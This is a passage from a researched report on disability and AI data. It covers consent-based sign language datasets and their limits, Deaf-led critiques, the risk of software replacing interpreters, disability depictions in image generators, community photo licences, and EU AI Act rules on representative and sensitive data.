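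Blurring faces, the usual way to anonymise video, removes part of the language. But *Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale* (2024) found that training on blurred video reduced accuracy only slightly, possibly because translation models were making little use of the face. If so, blurring will reduce accuracy more as models improve.

Another method reduces each signer to a moving skeleton of points, but *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer* (2024) cites evidence that signers can still be recognised from the skeleton. Software such as *DiffSLVA* (2023) gives the signer a different face while trying to keep the expressions, though a distinctive way of moving might still identify the signer. The details a model needs are the same ones that identify the person, as with the wheelchair user who travels backwards, so developers cannot rely on anonymisation in place of consent.

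### What ASL Citizen made possible

ASL Citizen shows that researchers can collect sign language videos with consent on a fairly large scale. Its team, from Microsoft and three universities, involved Deaf researchers in every part of the work. (A capital D usually marks identification with the culture of signing communities.) The 52 contributors, all Deaf or hard of hearing, filmed themselves in everyday settings. They read or watched consent materials that put ASL first, and received a $30 gift card for every 300 videos. The dataset contains 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs and is meant for a dictionary in which users look up a sign by performing it to a webcam.

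A model trained on these videos named the right sign 63% of the time for people it had never seen. The same type of model had scored 32% on WLASL, the largest earlier ASL collection of this kind, scraped from the web. On ASL Citizen videos of the 1,075 signs that both datasets cover, the new model scored 74% and the old one 8.5%, though using those videos favoured the new model.

More training data improved accuracy, but the gains shrank. Accuracy was 16% with a quarter of the training videos, 48% with half, 59% with three-quarters and 63% with all of them. It still ranged from 43% to 75% depending on the signer.

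Hong and Košecká (2026), in *MoGloss*, have since reached 78% on the same test. They first trained their model on about 1,100 hours of continuous signing from other datasets. Without that training, it scored 61%.

Translating whole sentences is much harder, and Desai, Berger and colleagues warn against using their single signs alone to do it. Researchers usually score translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference translation. Hong and Košecká's model scored 22 on signed Wikipedia articles when trained on all its translation data, 17 with half and 11 with a quarter.

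Some scores also look better than they should. Two-thirds of the test sentences in OpenASL, a popular dataset, come from videos that also appear in a common training set. After training on that set, Hong and Košecká's model scored 32 on sentences from those videos and 19 on the rest.

BLEU can also miss a wrong number or date in an otherwise similar sentence. *SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested translations with five-option questions about their content. The better of two specialised systems preserved the right answer to 75% of questions about German weather forecasts, but only 57% of those about everyday Chinese signing.

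Products have begun to appear despite these limits. In August 2026 Google released a free tool for its Android phones that turns ASL into text for web searches and messages. The headline of Glenn (2026), *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*, repeats the restriction on the tool's use.

### A Deaf-led review of the field

Because data are scarce, researchers often use whatever signing they can find. Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024) examined the consequences in *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*. All five are deaf or hard of hearing, and two had worked on the ASL Citizen dataset.

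They searched an online archive of computing papers for "sign language" and found 222 papers from January 2021 to November 2023. They kept those about systems that take signing as input, which excluded work on signing avatars. Two reviewers judged each abstract, and a third broke ties. This left 137 papers. They then removed papers from 2021 and 2022 that had never been formally published, which left 111, and excluded ten more after closer reading. Two people coded each of the remaining 101 papers for its motivation, datasets, labels and use of earlier models, and a third resolved disagreements.

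Sixty-four papers presented their work mainly as a way to overcome communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. The reviewers agree that such barriers exist but object that many papers portray deaf people as deficient and overlook the ways they already manage these barriers, such as writing. The focus on translation also crowds out research on sign languages for their own sake, such as how small changes in a sign's form affect its meaning.

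Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues found in their small survey of signers that Deaf people often want translation too. The review's complaint is more persuasive as an objection to who sets the agenda than to translation as a goal. But the reviewers did not record whether each paper had Deaf authors, so their figures cannot show that Deaf-led teams choose different problems.

Their evidence on labels is more direct. Half the papers (51) relied on glosses, written words that stand for signs. Linguists use glosses as a partial record alongside the video, but many AI papers treat them as a translation. WLASL uses the gloss "PRESENT" for two different signs, one meaning a gift and the other meaning the current time. It also has separate glosses, "DORM" and "DORMITORY", for one sign, so a model can recognise that sign correctly and still be marked wrong. More videos labelled this way would teach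 a model distinctions that belong to English. Glosses also cannot fully capture signs that point to a place or trace a shape in the air.

### How a dataset can grow without more Deaf signing

The review identified 43 public datasets. Sixteen contained only deaf or hard-of-hearing signers, 11 had a mixture, three had only interpreters, and 12 did not specify who the signers were. The paper's categories leave one dataset unaccounted for. The three interpreter-only datasets, all taken from broadcasts, dominated research on continuous signing, with 41 of 60 papers using them.

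British Sign Language (BSL) shows how this affects a dataset's make-up. The BSL Corpus, which linguists built from conversations, has 125 hours of signing by 249 people. BOBSL, taken from interpreted BBC programmes, has 1,467 hours by 39 people. Together they have almost 13 times as much signing as the BSL Corpus alone, but 92% of it is by interpreters.

Most interpreters are hearing, and many learned to sign later in life. On television they must also keep up with speech, which can affect what they include and how they phrase it. Tang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China in which fewer than 10% could fully understand television interpreting, because hearing interpreters usually follow Chinese grammar. The largest dataset for a single sign language that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list is 1,985 hours of Chinese broadcast news. The survey did not assess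 that footage, but its results are a good reason to ask deaf viewers whether they understand the footage before training a model on it.

Datasets built from web videos have a similar problem. WLASL draws partly on ASL teaching material, and its makers did not establish whether its 119 signers were deaf or how well they signed.

Admitting only "fluent" Deaf signers would also exclude many deaf people. About 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, and many learn to sign late because doctors often discourage it. Sem-Lex, another large ASL dataset, defined fluent signers as people who learned in childhood and discarded any sign missing from a fixed list. The reviewers point out that sign dictionaries have historically favoured white signers' usage, so a dataset could include Black signers but discard some of the signs they use with one another.

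ASL Citizen has a related weakness. It asked contributors to copy a model signer's version of each sign, which made the labels reliable but discouraged people from using their own variants. Deaf researchers took part throughout, so their involvement does not remove the conflict between reliable labels and natural signing. Desai, De Meulder and colleagues include ASL Citizen in their criticism and admit that Deaf leaders may not have all the answers. They argue that Deaf people should still lead because they have more at stake in such decisions, and that hearing researchers who don't sign may not notice there is a decision to make.

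### How translation software could weaken the right to an interpreter

Better data would not determine how institutions use sign language AI. De Meulder (2025), in *Deaf in AI*, argues that the software could erode deaf people's rights step by step. Governments often see interpreters as expensive and hard to arrange. They may first introduce AI where mistakes matter little, such as in train announcements, and deaf people may accept it there. Officials then get used to it and extend it to hospitals or courts. Deaf people who read and write well may cope, but others could lose the interpreters they depend on.

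De Meulder calls access rights "slippery slope rights" because something similar has happened before. Deaf people objected to hospitals using remote interpreters on video screens, citing unreliable connections and a lack of privacy, yet health care providers now consider the practice acceptable in some situations.

The second part of the argument concerns sign language itself. Deaf people already simplify or adjust their signing so that interpreters can follow it. If software trained on interpreters recognises only certain kinds of signing, users may have to adjust their signing again. People who use Black ASL, people whose other disabilities affect their signing, and users of smaller sign languages would probably have to adapt most. Interpreting courses might also teach with the software, which would pass its errors on to new interpreters.

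### Evidence of substitution so far

De Meulder's evidence that technology is replacing interpreters is anecdotal. In some European countries, services increasingly direct young deaf adults to speech-to-text software when their allotted interpreting hours run out or no interpreter is available. This supports the concern about cost, but the software captions speech and does not translate signing. The article also describes an imagined scene in which a court provides AI translation to a deaf person who had asked for an interpreter.

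Interpreting services are under pressure for other reasons too. *Who owns our access?*, a report by the British interpreters' union NUBSLI, describes a shift towards competitive tendering, large agencies and remote platforms. A fall in face-to-face interpreting would therefore not by itself show that AI was the cause. In some places the alternative to software may be no interpreter at all. Cregor (2026), in *Jewish Deaf Association trains BSL workers to interpret at hospital appointments*, reports that the charity trained the workers because of shortages in the National Health Service.

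De Meulder documents no case of an institution replacing interpreters with sign language translation software. This is only mildly reassuring, because the software has not been good enough for many institutions to want it. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues judge that current systems cannot translate in real time at high quality. Companies sell software for the opposite direction, from English into signing, and Signapse offers it for broadcasts, transport and websites. These are mostly the lower-risk settings where De Meulder expects the shift away from interpreters to begin. A better test would be to track how often hospitals and courts grant requests for a human interpreter as translation improves.

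### Deaf people who want the technology

Some deaf people would like to rely less on interpreters. An interpreter at a medical appointment hears private information, and the deaf person often has to brief and manage the interpreter. De Meulder recounts a conversation with a deaf European professional who had good access to interpreters but was tired of the logistics, the condescension and the loss of privacy. This person hoped AI "might finally free us from this system", but expected a backlash if they said so publicly.

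Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025), in *Nothing about us without us*, surveyed people across five continents, including 33 who were deaf or hard of hearing. Of these 33, 21 said developers should build sign language technologies and one said they should not. The other 11 gave open answers, often supporting the technologies on conditions such as Deaf involvement. One respondent said interpreters were expensive and often unavailable, so the respondent's hearing children had also gone without some services. Another feared hearing people would become less willing to accommodate deaf people, thinking "there's an app for that".

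Among the 21 deaf respondents, 81% worried about hearing people making money from the technology, and 71% worried about how few deaf people lead or contribute to the work. The responses show that people can support the technology while distrusting its developers. The percentages may not hold more widely, because the sample is small, the researchers are all hearing, and they recruited largely online.

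These respondents' hopes are compatible with De Meulder's warning if software adds to the right to an interpreter without replacing it. Patients could then use an app for privacy, or insist on a human interpreter if they found the app unreliable. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues recommend writing the limits into public bodies' guidance on buying such software, and ruling out AI as a replacement for qualified interpreters in health care, legal interviews and immigration hearings. Such limits will matter more as the data improve, because a system trained on fluent Deaf signers would serve its users better but also look like a more credible way to save money on interpreters.

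## Images of disabled people: community datasets and the terms set on their use

An image generator makes pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Training it on more pictures of disabled people will not necessarily improve how it depicts them, because published pictures have often shown disabled people as pitiable, comic or heroic. For *"They only care to show us the wheelchair"* (2024), Mack, Qadri and colleagues held focus groups in which disabled people discussed generated pictures. According to a summary of the results in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026), the pictures repeatedly showed disabled people as sad, lonely, inactive or incapable. Wheelchairs and other equipment were often more prominent than the people using them, which participants called dehumanising. *Disability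 Representations* (Tevissen, 2024) also found clear biases in generated pictures of disability.

Later tests still find that image generators depict disability narrowly by default. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked two generators for 100 pictures of "a person with a disability" and 100 each of a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They used software to measure how closely the general pictures resembled the specific ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

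| Compared with "a person with a disability" | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A person with mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| A blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Both generators depicted disability as mobility impairment by default, though DALL·E 3 did so less strongly. Tian and colleagues made the images in July 2025, but both generators date from 2023. Researchers are still developing tests, such as the INCLUDE-BENCH benchmark in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026), for newer generators.

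### What developers' fixes changed

Tian and colleagues chose these two generators because their developers had taken different precautions. Stable Diffusion's developers did little to their training data beyond filtering out sexual material. OpenAI removed both violent and sexual pictures from the training data for its DALL·E generators, then gave some of the remaining pictures more weight to restore the balance that the filtering had changed. For DALL·E 3, it also blocked certain prompts, had ChatGPT rewrite others, and tried to diversify the people shown when a prompt didn't specify their characteristics.

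These precautions may explain DALL·E 3's weaker default, but they did not clearly make its pictures less negative. Tian and colleagues asked both generators for pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. Software classified the overall mood as negative in 99% of Stable Diffusion's pictures and 88% of DALL·E 3's. But three human judges, who compared the two generators' pictures in pairs, chose DALL·E 3's as more negative in 66 of 93 comparisons. DALL·E 3's scenes were more detailed, and Tian and colleagues suggest that such details can add emotional depth but also reinforce stereotypes. There were only three judges, and nobody checked whether any of them was disabled. The generators also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the precautions.

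Other researchers have found that users can reduce skewed depictions of gender, age and race by writing more specific prompts. But a user who asks for "a teacher using a Braille display" still depends on the generator to draw the device correctly and put the hands in the right place. The usual automatic scores for generated pictures are a poor check on this. Thieme and colleagues cite evidence that these scores are often low for accurate pictures of assistive devices and high for wrong ones, such as a Braille display drawn as a sheet of paper.

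### What three organisations counted as a good picture

Thieme and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, asked disability organisations what makes a good depiction. Two disability experts had already reviewed pictures from 662 prompts covering ten kinds of disability, and found the most faults in those of people with dwarfism or vision impairments. The team therefore recruited two Kenyan organisations, one that supports more than 3,000 learners with vision impairments and one of about 600 people of short stature, and an American organisation for people with dwarfism that has more than 7,500 members.

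One person led the work at each organisation. The leads first chose about ten photographs that showed their community well and explained why. They then arranged the main themes as if for a magazine, which made them think about how outsiders would see each picture. They also discussed the themes with members. The researchers asked for good examples because they did not want disabled people to spend the project looking at insulting ones.

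The Kenyan lead for vision impairment could not find any pictures online that avoided stereotypes such as the white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog. He wanted pictures of education and work, including a blind DJ and girls using digital Braille devices. The Braille pictures had to show the device in use, with the person's hands correctly placed, preferably in a class with sighted pupils.

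The two organisations for people with dwarfism had different priorities. The Kenyan one emphasised education, professional success and the diversity of its members, who come from 42 tribes. One of its photographs shows footballers of short stature playing a match. The American one emphasised family, friendship and celebration. Its lead kept a photograph of entertainers with dwarfism but recropped it to include the audience, who were also members, so that it would show people enjoying themselves together rather than performers on display. The organisations also preferred different terms, "people of short stature" in Kenya and "people with dwarfism" in the United States. A single dataset labelled "dwarfism" would have hidden these differences.

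Members of the same organisation also disagreed. At a workshop in Nairobi, blind people who lived in the city worried that rural scenes would reinforce stereotypes, but recognised that leaving out rural members would be unfair. The lead had assumed that blind people did not farm until he visited rural areas and met many blind farmers. He then added farming to the collection.

The American lead faced a harder choice between accurate and aspirational images. People of average height often stare at people with dwarfism, and a generator could leave the staring out of its pictures. She was open to that, but said she would still feel "validated" if some pictures included it, because it is part of her community's experience.

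### Collecting 400 photographs

Each organisation had to gather 400 photographs. The researchers proposed five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 pictures, so that no subject would dominate a model trained on them. But graduation needed few pictures, while work needed many to cover different jobs. The Kenyan vision organisation found only seven pictures for the digital economy and 13 for farming. The American organisation had to decide how to cover about 400 types of dwarfism with 400 photographs.

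The leads wrote a sentence or two explaining why each picture was a good depiction and drew labelled boxes around up to five people or objects that mattered to the community. An AI model turned the explanations into prompts. At first the leads labelled irrelevant things such as wall clocks, so the researchers narrowed the instructions. Members of the American organisation asked who would choose the words describing them, and were reassured that their own lead would.

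Consent was hardest to get for pictures of groups and children. The Kenyan vision organisation excluded pictures with strangers in them and worked through schools to get guardians' approval. The American organisation avoided needing guardians' approval by asking adults with dwarfism to donate their own childhood photographs.

The leads each worked on the project three days a week for three months, or roughly a day for every ten photographs. Microsoft paid the organisations, but the leads found the balancing time-consuming and mentally demanding. Some members had no part in the consultations. Rural people and young children missed the Nairobi workshop, elderly members were absent from the Kenyan short-stature consultation, and the American lead consulted only board members and committee chairs.

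The project also did not show that the photographs improve an image generator, which Thieme and colleagues leave to future work. They think 400 good pictures could help fine-tune an existing model, though that is far too few to train one from scratch.

### Scoring pictures against a community's preferences

A team that included Microsoft researchers has since reported a way to use the collections without changing a generator. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes software that predicts how an organisation's lead would rate a generated picture. The researchers gave 100 prompts from each collection to three generators, which produced about 300 pictures per community. Each lead rated their community's pictures from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small Microsoft model on each lead's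 ratings.

They tested the scorers on pictures made from new prompts, such as "A blind person cooking". The table uses Kendall's tau to show how closely each method's ranking of the pictures matched the lead's. A tau of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Method | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, a standard measure of whether a picture fits its prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
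| LLaVAScore, an AI model's judgement of the same thing | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| The Microsoft model before fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If no pictures tied, a tau of 0.50 would mean that the scorer ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the lead, and 0.22 would mean 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the scorers' advantage over LLaVAScore was small and could be due to chance.

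The researchers also used the scorers as filters, discarding any picture predicted to rate below 4. Before fine-tuning, the model let through 95–100% of the pictures the leads considered bad, while the community scorers let through 20–50% of them and kept 69–90% of the good ones.

Each scorer learned from one person's ratings. The researchers defend this by saying that the leads had spent months consulting members and had the authority to speak for them. But when the lead for vision impairment rated some pictures again six months later, agreement with the earlier ratings was only 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A scorer is unlikely to predict a person's ratings more reliably than that person can repeat them.

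A filter based on approval could also narrow the range of depictions. Many of the published prompts describe people as "confident", "proud" or "joyful". A generator that showed only such pictures could replace the stereotype of the pitiable disabled person with that of the hero who overcomes every obstacle, which Thieme and colleagues also criticise. It might also remove the staring that the American lead wanted to keep. The researchers say diversity needs a separate measure.

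### Sexualised fakes

The researchers removed sexual pictures so that the leads would not have to see or rate them. The scorers are therefore untested against a form of abuse that has spread on social media. In March 2025, 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* exposed a network of Instagram accounts that stole videos of real women and altered their faces to give them the features of Down syndrome. The accounts sent viewers to sites that sold sexual content.

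The practice extended beyond one network. A BBC investigation carried in Capital Business' *Instagram investigating AI profiles 'fetishising' disabled people* (2026) found dozens of profiles with AI-generated pictures of disabled women. Some showed women with missing limbs, visible scars or wheelchairs, often in revealing clothes and sexualised positions. Instagram's owner, Meta, began investigating. The OECD's *AI Generates Fetishised Images of Disabled Women, Sparking Outrage* (2026) reports that many of the pictures were not labelled as AI-generated and that British charities condemned them as exploitative.

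None of these reports links the accounts to a dataset made by a disability organisation. The network that 404 Media found needed only stolen videos and face-altering software, so keeping community photographs private would not have stopped it. But the accounts show that people will pay for convincing fakes of disabled women. A collection of accurate, well-described photographs could make such fakes easier to produce, especially for conditions that generators still draw badly. If a well-meaning developer can fine-tune a model with 400 pictures, somebody selling pornography may be able to do the same, and the collections also include identifiable children.

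Platforms might not remove AI-generated sexualized videos that impersonate people. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) concerns a video that impersonated a woman, who was not described as disabled. Meta decided the video did not break its rules on nudity and sexual activity and left it visible to adults. In February 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up the case.

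### A licence built clause by clause

The three organisations set conditions on their photographs through licences, which tell other people what they may do with a work protected by copyright. In *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) describe how they interviewed the leads, taught them the basics of licensing in a 90-minute webinar, and helped each one complete a worksheet. It started from two standard Creative Commons licences and let the leads add terms of their own:

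1. The base licence was either CC0 or CC BY-SA. CC0 lets anybody use the pictures for any purpose without giving credit. CC BY-SA lets people copy, alter and sell them if they credit the source and follow the share-alike rule.
2. The attribution clause specified whom users must credit.
3. The clause on allowed uses covered purposes, such as making public spaces accessible, and settings, such as schools, charities or companies. It also covered whether users could alter the pictures.
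4. The restrictions clause offered a list of prohibitions, including pornography and surveillance, with space for more.
5. The share-alike clause required anyone who made something new from the pictures to release it on the same terms.
6. The values clause stated what the community stood for, such as disability justice.

All three leads chose CC BY-SA because they associated credit and share-alike with keeping control. Their other choices differed.

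| Organisation | What it wanted to allow | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | Research, AI training and testing, accessibility work, socially beneficial products | Altering the pictures, defamation, pornography, surveillance, use without credit, claiming sole ownership of anything made from them |
| Short stature, Kenya | Media, research, education, AI development, possibly some commercial use | Defamation, pornography, surveillance, stigmatising content, discriminatory profiling, breaches of privacy, identifying the people shown |
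| Dwarfism, United States | Fair inclusion in depictions of disability and diversity | Use by the media or for-profit organisations, any pharmaceutical use, entertainment such as wrestling or circus acts |

Past harm influenced these choices. The Kenyan vision organisation had seen people turn pictures of disabled people into memes, so its lead accepted their use in newspapers but opposed any use on social media, especially of children's pictures. The American organisation had long refused requests to use its materials to market treatments for dwarfism. Its licence bans both advertising and medical research, and includes the words "we do not wish to be altered or changed". Some of the organisation's 7,500 members may see treatment differently, and its lead worried about leading her community "astray".

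Like the blind contributors who wanted to limit reuse to certain fields, the leads cared about purposes that a standard form does not cover. But some of their terms conflict with the base licence, CC BY-SA, which expressly permits alteration and commercial use. The Kenyan vision organisation forbids alteration, and the American organisation forbids use by companies. Creative Commons already has standard terms against altering a work or using it commercially, but no base licence on the worksheet included them. A company accused of breaking the added terms could cite the standard text, and a court would have to decide which prevailed.

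Taken literally, the American licence would also exclude most companies that make image generators, including Microsoft, much as StammerTalk's non-commercial terms exclude the companies that make speech recognisers.

### Whether a licence can bind someone who trains on the pictures

A copyright licence has force only where the law requires permission. Posting one of the photographs in an advertisement would normally require permission, but training a model on it may not, if a court accepts many American developers' argument that training is fair use. A developer could then ignore the licence's terms on training. The organisation would also have to obtain the rights to each picture before licensing it, usually from the photographer.

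A contract can fill part of this gap. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation*, the organisations released their collections on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, and decide who may have access. Anyone who accepts the terms to download the pictures makes a promise that doesn't depend on copyright alone. But the promise generally binds only the person who made it, and someone who later gets a copy from that person may not have agreed to any terms.

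Even a binding term is of little use if nobody notices a breach. An organisation might recognise a member's photograph in an advertisement, but it could hardly tell from a generated picture that a model had trained on 400 of its photographs among millions of others. It is also unclear whether share-alike would apply to the model, its pictures or neither. The Kenyan vision lead asked whether Hugging Face would monitor compliance or whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them. Choksi and colleagues had no complete answer. Suing someone abroad would be hard for organisations with little money or legal expertise, one of which relies on volunteers.

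The licences will probably work best against organisations with a reputation to protect. A drug company that used the American pictures to advertise a treatment would be easy to identify, and the licence would help the organisation behind the pictures explain publicly what the company had done wrong. An anonymous account selling sexual pictures has little to fear from the licence. People who make fakes can open accounts on Hugging Face, though the American lead took some comfort in thinking that its users were not "the average person off the street".

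Choksi and colleagues want websites that host datasets to record who uses each dataset, handle requests to remove pictures, and work with bodies that can enforce a community's terms. Removing a dataset would not change models already trained on it, so vetting people before they download the pictures matters more than taking the pictures down later.

An organisation could also share its standards without sharing its members' photographs. The community scorers were trained on generated pictures and the leads' ratings, so a developer could use them to filter or adjust a generator without seeing any member's face. The prompts would still carry some details from the photographs, and a generator would learn less from the ratings than it might from the photographs. In its contract, however, Microsoft asked each organisation to release its photographs openly, so the leads were choosing conditions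 for a release their organisations had already agreed to.

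## European Union law: the duty to use representative data

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, binds any company that sells a covered system in the EU, wherever the company is based, whereas the disability organisations that licensed their photographs could bind only people who accepted their terms. From December 2027, Article 10 will require the data behind "high-risk" systems to be "sufficiently representative". A 2026 amendment already allows companies to use sensitive data, including data about disability, to find and correct bias.

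### What Article 10 requires

A system counts as high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act or belongs to certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The listed purposes include choosing job applicants, according to van Bekkum's working draft *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024). Article 10 applies mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Under the Act, an organisation that uses the system is a deployer. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

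The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The words "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible" soften these requirements, but the Commission's summary on the same page, which is not legally binding, omits both.

Article 10 sets no number or formula for "sufficiently representative" data. The standard depends on the system's intended purpose and on the people "in relation to whom" the provider intends it to be used. For a hiring tool, those people are the applicants, not the recruiters who operate it. The wording fits having enough records for each group better than it fits strict proportionality, which can leave too few records from a small group to test the system on.

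Several less prominent parts of the article address problems that more records cannot solve. Providers must examine their assumptions about what the data measure, which should lead them to question, for example, a hospital tool that uses spending as a measure of illness. They must label and clean data suitably, look for biases likely to cause discrimination or endanger people, and take steps to correct them. They must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to fill them. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory notes that help courts interpret it, applies the standard of representativeness to labels too (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

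However, Article 10 does not require providers to consult the people represented in the data, including disabled people, or to give them a say in what the system is for.

### When companies may use data about disability

To find out whether a system treats disabled people worse, a provider usually has to know which people in its data are disabled. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits companies from using such information. Disability, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" it protects most strictly. Companies can ask for explicit consent, but van Bekkum points out that in many situations they cannot obtain legally valid consent.

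The AI Act therefore included an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception into a new Article 4a and widened it. A company may now use special-category data if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and if it meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
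- The company limits reuse by technical means and applies up-to-date security, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The company's records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

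The original exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a adds the deployers of those systems, along with the providers and deployers of every other AI system or model. The omnibus justifies this by pointing out that deployers can also introduce bias, and that systems outside the high-risk list, such as software that scores applications for permits or licences, can do serious harm. The new rule allows the added organisations to check for bias but does not require them to.

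The EU kept the safeguards despite a proposal to relax them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, the European Data Protection Board (which brings together national privacy regulators) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (which oversees EU institutions) supported widening the exception in principle, but wanted to keep the stricter test and limit the new uses to serious biases. The final law restores "strictly necessary" throughout and limits the new uses to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

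### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament (2026) adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, so Article 4a is in force, although some commentary still calls it a proposal. The amendment also postponed Article 10, which would otherwise have applied to hiring tools from August 2026. The official reason was that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready.

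| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Article 4a: permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10 for listed purposes, such as hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 10 for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, likewise describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028. Article 4a's permission to gather sensitive data came into force before the duty to use representative data so that providers could lawfully prepare. For more than a year, a company may therefore gather sensitive data before it has to meet the standard that justifies gathering it.

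Some systems will be exempt from the standard for longer. Article 10 will not apply to a hiring tool that a company puts on the market before 2 December 2027, unless the company later changes its design significantly or the tool is intended for public authorities. The Commission can also limit Article 10 for medical devices and other regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection.

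The omnibus addresses one danger to disabled people more directly. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban could help the women whose videos were stolen and altered to suggest Down syndrome, if they can still be identified. It does not cover sexual images of invented disabled women.

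### Whether more disability data corrects bias

Philippa Duell-Piening, a scholar of disability and human rights, criticises the policy behind these rules in *The Limits of Representation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She questions the assumptions that more disability data corrects bias, that companies can safeguard this data, and that collecting it can respect human rights.

"Bias" can mean wrong or discriminatory results, output that stereotypes a group, or people's habit of trusting a computer's recommendation. Duell-Piening argues that representative data mainly addresses wrong results. A more balanced dataset would not, for example, stop a recruiter from deferring to a computer's bad score.

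She also doubts that representative data can always correct wrong results. Under the UN disability convention, disability arises when a long-term impairment meets barriers in society. Health records describe the impairment but contain little information about the barriers. Disabled people also differ so much from one another that many subgroups are tiny, and some may remain scarce in the data whatever developers do. She concludes that if representative data cannot correct the bias, it is hard to argue that collecting the data is necessary.

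This conclusion matters legally because Article 4a permits only what is strictly necessary. The conclusion is strongest for people such as the wheelchair user who travels backwards. It is weaker for people who stutter, since fine-tuning on their recordings has improved speech recognition. A company should therefore have to show, for its own system, why it expects more data to help. The argument is also a weaker objection to using data for testing than for training, because a few hundred records may be enough to reveal a difference in error rates, even if no amount of extra training data would remove it.

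### Whether companies can keep the data safe

Researchers can sometimes extract personal data from a trained model, and Duell-Piening warns that rare information may be the easiest to expose. Removing a name may not hide somebody with an unusual combination of characteristics, just as it may not hide the wheelchair user filmed at a crossing. Duell-Piening gives the example of a record that links a person's migration background, sexual orientation and disability.

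The deletion rule works better for test data than for training data. A provider that uses disability records only to compare error rates can delete them and keep the results. If it trains the model on them, the model may retain traces of the records after the provider deletes the originals. Deletion also means that a provider that later changes its model may have to ask disabled people for the same information again.

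The rule against sharing the data should stop a provider from selling its test records to an insurer. Read literally, it would also prevent a disability organisation or an outside auditor from inspecting those records to check the provider's conclusions. Many people who stutter wanted updates on how others used their recordings and a way to ask questions. Article 4a requires the provider to document its reasons, but not to report back to the people whose data it uses.

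### What the UN disability convention requires

The EU and its member states are parties to the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which supports both data collection and limits on it. Article 31 requires governments to collect the statistics and research data they need to put the convention into practice. Duell-Piening acknowledges that the committee monitoring the convention has mainly encouraged this collection as a way to address discrimination.

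Article 4 requires governments to consult disabled people closely and involve them actively in decisions that affect them. Article 3 protects individual autonomy, including "freedom to make one's own choices". Duell-Piening infers that disabled people should help shape the law on how others categorise and use disability data, and that individuals should be able to describe their own identity and decide whether to disclose it.

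These duties are compatible if disabled people help to design a survey and can decline to answer it. They conflict when too few people answer and a government or company wants fuller data. Article 31 places a duty on governments and gives companies no right to anyone's records, so it does not settle that conflict in a company's favour.

Duell-Piening fears that the demand for representative data will lead organisations to press people for information, for example by requiring irrelevant personal details from anyone who wants an essential service. She quotes European human rights bodies, which warned that the amendment could legitimise "a substantial increase in the scale and scope" of sensitive data collection. Her research on refugees with disabilities makes her especially wary, because disclosure is riskier for some people than for others and many people have good reasons to stay silent.

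Article 4a rests on the public interest in fighting discrimination, so a company that meets its conditions can use information it already holds without consent. This supports her concern about autonomy, although the article does not oblige anyone to disclose a disability. It is harder to judge whether companies will also start asking for much more information, because the rule has been in force for little more than four months.

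### Finding discrimination without knowing who is affected

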